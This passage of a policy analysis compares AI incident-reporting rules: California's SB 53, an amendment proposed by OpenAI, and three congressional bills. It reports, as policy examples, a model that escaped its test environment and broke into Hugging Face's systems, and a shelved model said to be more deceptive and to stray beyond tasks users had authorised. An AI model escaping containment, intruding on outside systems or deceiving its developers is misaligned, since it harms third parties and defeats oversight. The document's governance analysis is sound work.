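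The second row of the table doesn't support requiring a report either, because nothing suggests that the hack came near the scale of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The last row comes closest because it doesn't require an injury. But escaping a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the developer, and one hack may not show that a catastrophe has become much more likely. The state evidently wasn't persuaded by the argument for a report, which would be stronger if OpenAI's agents hid their activity from the company during the earlier breakout.

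Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also reads the state laws as requiring actual harm, and notes that the Great American AI Act, the wider federal draft from which FRONTIER developed, did not. Without a harm requirement, a company might have to report every test in which a model briefly did something unexpected, and officials could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. But California's requirement excludes cases where a model breaks into another company's computers, which most people would call serious.

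The RAISE Act could not have filled the gap in July, because enforcement in New York starts in January 2027. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, probably would have filled it. That bill defined an incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its examples included a model acting without a user's request. OpenAI could have argued that the hack of one company did not increase that risk, but it would have had to make that argument to an official. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed it.

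### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that stayed inside

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

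If nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra for real work, California law required no transparency report on it. The company's general safety framework covered the model but did not have to mention it. Any further duty depended on what OpenAI's staff did with it:

- If they used it for ordinary work and the company assessed the catastrophic risks, a summary of that assessment belonged in a quarterly filing.
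- If they used it but the company made no assessment, there was nothing to summarise, although OpenAI might then have broken its own framework.
- If the company only tested the model and put it away, it could argue that there had been no internal use to report.

In Europe, OpenAI probably had to notify the Commission, because it intended to sell the model. It is still unsettled whether staff use alone could also have required a full Model Report. If OpenAI built GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model, and the November release would bring both under its authority. The public doesn't know whether the two models share a pre-training run.

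There is a decent argument for not requiring a report in a case like this. OpenAI tested its model, found a problem and held the model back, which is what a safety policy is for. A company that expects bad publicity for cancelling a launch may be more reluctant to cancel the next one.

A model's weights still exist after a company shelves it, so staff might use it or an intruder might steal it. The company might also train its successor with the same methods. Knowing why a company cancelled a model can help other developers avoid the same mistake. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned a release and someone had to explain why it wasn't coming. If a model was never meant for customers, nobody would have to explain publicly why it was dropped.

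### Companies' own reviews

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview before giving it to staff in February 2026, which was one of the steps Apollo recommended. This is an early trigger when counted from first staff use. For M, the check would take place on day 59.

The review was voluntary and covered only whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic did not have to send the results to any outside body. It disclosed the review publicly 42 days later, in the system card that accompanied the partner release. If Anthropic had kept the model in-house permanently, it could have kept the review private.

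OpenAI is also rewriting its internal safety rules because of the Hugging Face hack, according to Constantin. Companies can make or reverse such changes in weeks, while the federal bills would take a year or more to have their full effect. Checking a model before staff begin ordinary use of it doesn't protect anyone if the model escapes during an earlier test, unless the company runs a similar check on the test environment.

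### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, which the company had once opposed. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security, throughout their development.

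For M, the monitoring would begin on day 0, the same starting point as the reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. That duty covered companies' plans and test results, whereas OpenAI's amendment covers what a model does to outsiders while the company is building it.

Changing the definition of an incident matters more than changing the stage at which reporting starts. If California extended its existing rules to training but kept the injury requirement, the Hugging Face hack still wouldn't be reportable. OpenAI's wording has no injury requirement, and the word "could" suggests that an attempt might count even if no data leaked.

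OpenAI's proposed definition, which fits the incident it had already disclosed, is narrow in other ways too. It requires both a breach of security controls and a threat to confidential information, so it would not cover a model that shut down an outside service without exposing any data, sabotaged OpenAI's own code, or copied its weights to a server it had rented legitimately. These cases are closer to the loss of control that Apollo's researchers feared than a break-in at another company is.

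Monitoring for incidents also doesn't ensure that developers report them. For that, California would have to require a report, with a deadline, whenever monitoring finds an incident. Still, the proposal is useful evidence of what a developer considers practical, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have volunteered for duties during training if it thought it couldn't carry them out.

### Three bills in Congress

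*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in when their duties begin.

#### FRONTIER

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public wording. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version. On 19 November, Trahan announced that she had published a summary of a revised bill and that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The details here come from the July version, so the revision may have changed some of them.

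The July text copies California's definition of "deploy" and its deadline, so the transparency report on M would be due by day 120. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal-use risks at least every three months. A company could propose another schedule, as in California, but the department would have to agree to it.

Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Since any loss of control counts, the rule would probably have covered OpenAI's case. A developer might object that the bill applies only to models that companies offer or use in interstate or foreign commerce, and that this excludes a model under test. That objection would be hard to defend in this case because the model had just broken into another company over the internet.

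Three further provisions address problems that SB 53 leaves open:

- **Changes in access.** A "substantial modification" means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Opening M to the public on day 150 could therefore require a second report even if the model itself were identical to the one the partners had.
- **Confidential releases.** A developer could postpone the public report when it gives out a model under security-related confidentiality obligations, provided that the Commerce Department gets the report by then. If M's partners were working under such terms, officials would get the report on day 120 and the public on day 150.
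- **Outside checks.** The largest developers would hire a licensed organisation to assess their risk management at least every six months, including for models they use only in-house. This applies to companies with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in the previous three years.

None of this would have let officials block staff use. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release even seriously dangerous models, and that it would override state laws immediately, years before the new assessors were ready. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and would let the government block dangerous models, though it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

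On 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was also seeking new wording on containment in response to the Hugging Face hack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment rule would apply to the test environment before anything went wrong. Incident reports, written after a failure, would complement the rule because they can show officials which precautions keep failing.

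#### MONITOR

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Independent organisations would do the checking.

The trigger is therefore release, as in California, but the bill requires permission as well as a report. M would need approval by day 150 at the latest, or by day 120 if the partner programme counts as a release. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra would need no approval if the company never released it. In September, before he introduced the bill, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Permanent monitors could notice a problem before release, but their usefulness would depend on whether they could examine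 models not yet up for approval.

#### SAFE AI

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has the earliest trigger of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal or external deployment. They would test M before day 60, and they would test a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before the company's staff could use it, even if it were never released to customers.

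The draft would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, the activity that most concerned Apollo in 2025. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim even if no one had filed a report.

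Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Evaluators testing a model before internal deployment would be running the same kind of exercise from which models escaped in 2026, so they would need a secure environment too.

| Rule or proposal | What starts the main duty | Date for Model M | If M never leaves the company |
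|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Deployment to outsiders | Day 120 | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports if someone is hurt |
| Anthropic's review | First staff use | Before day 60 | The company decides what to publish |
| OpenAI's amendment | Training or evaluation | Day 0 | Monitoring continues |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Deployment to outsiders | Day 120 | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports without an injury requirement |
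| MONITOR | Release | Before day 120 or day 150 | No approval needed |
| SAFE AI | Internal or external deployment | Before day 60 | Government tests before staff use |

### Objections to an earlier trigger

An early report may describe a model that soon changes. That matters more to future customers than to a regulator who wants to know how staff are using the model now. Periodic reports also reflect changes better than a single report does.

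Three months between reports may still be too long. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and released its successor before the end of November, so the whole episode could fall between two filings. A sensible rule might require a short notice when staff start using a much stronger model and a fuller summary each quarter. The rule would have to define "much stronger", and the 10^26 threshold doesn't do that because it would treat all of a company's leading models alike.

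A related complaint is that the tests aren't good enough yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in a federal framework OpenAI proposed, including evaluations for severe risks and comparable transparency reports, rely on methods that don't yet exist. This is a strong objection to a system of approvals, because a poor test could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports, because a developer doesn't need an agreed benchmark to recognise that its model has broken into someone else's computers.

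Companies also worry that a report on an unreleased model could reveal their plans to competitors and the model's weaknesses to attackers. Confidential filing addresses most of this concern, and the rules already use it. The FRONTIER bill would limit access to officials who need the information, but it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, and each additional office with a copy adds to the risk of a leak. A leaked summary would do less harm than leaked full test results, but short summaries are also less useful.

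The public can't check confidential reports. California plans to publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027, and FRONTIER would require something similar from 2028. People would then know how often models escape, but not which companies' models they were. An official who receives a worrying summary can ask questions, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could ask about the July hack before the company disclosed it.

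The cost of reports looks manageable, but the cost of inspections is harder to judge. SB 53's quarterly summaries come only from large developers and cover assessments that those companies have already made. Placing government evaluators inside each company would be far more expensive, and the delay might be a greater burden than the expense. If their tests of M took 30 days and the developer could not start them sooner, staff use would move from day 60 to day 90. That delay would burden companies that now use AI for much of their own research more than the cost of the paperwork would.

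I expect the hardest objection for regulators will be that reporting duties might discourage testing. A company that looks carefully for dangerous behaviour will find more of it. If each finding means a report, a fine or a lawsuit, the company has a reason to look less carefully. California's summaries already have this weakness, because they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make.

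Lawmakers can reduce the problem by distinguishing what a model does inside a test from what it does to outsiders. SB 53 and FRONTIER both exclude deception that a test was designed to provoke, and OpenAI's amendment is limited to threats against third parties. Under such a rule, a developer could run any number of alarming tests without filing a report as long as the model stayed contained, so the easiest way to avoid reporting would be to build a better test environment.

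A developer could still avoid reporting by not monitoring its models for incidents. The 15-day and 72-hour reporting periods start when the company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, and a company that keeps poor records of its tests may never do either. OpenAI's proposal is stronger on this point than the incident rules in SB 53 or the July FRONTIER text because it would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation.
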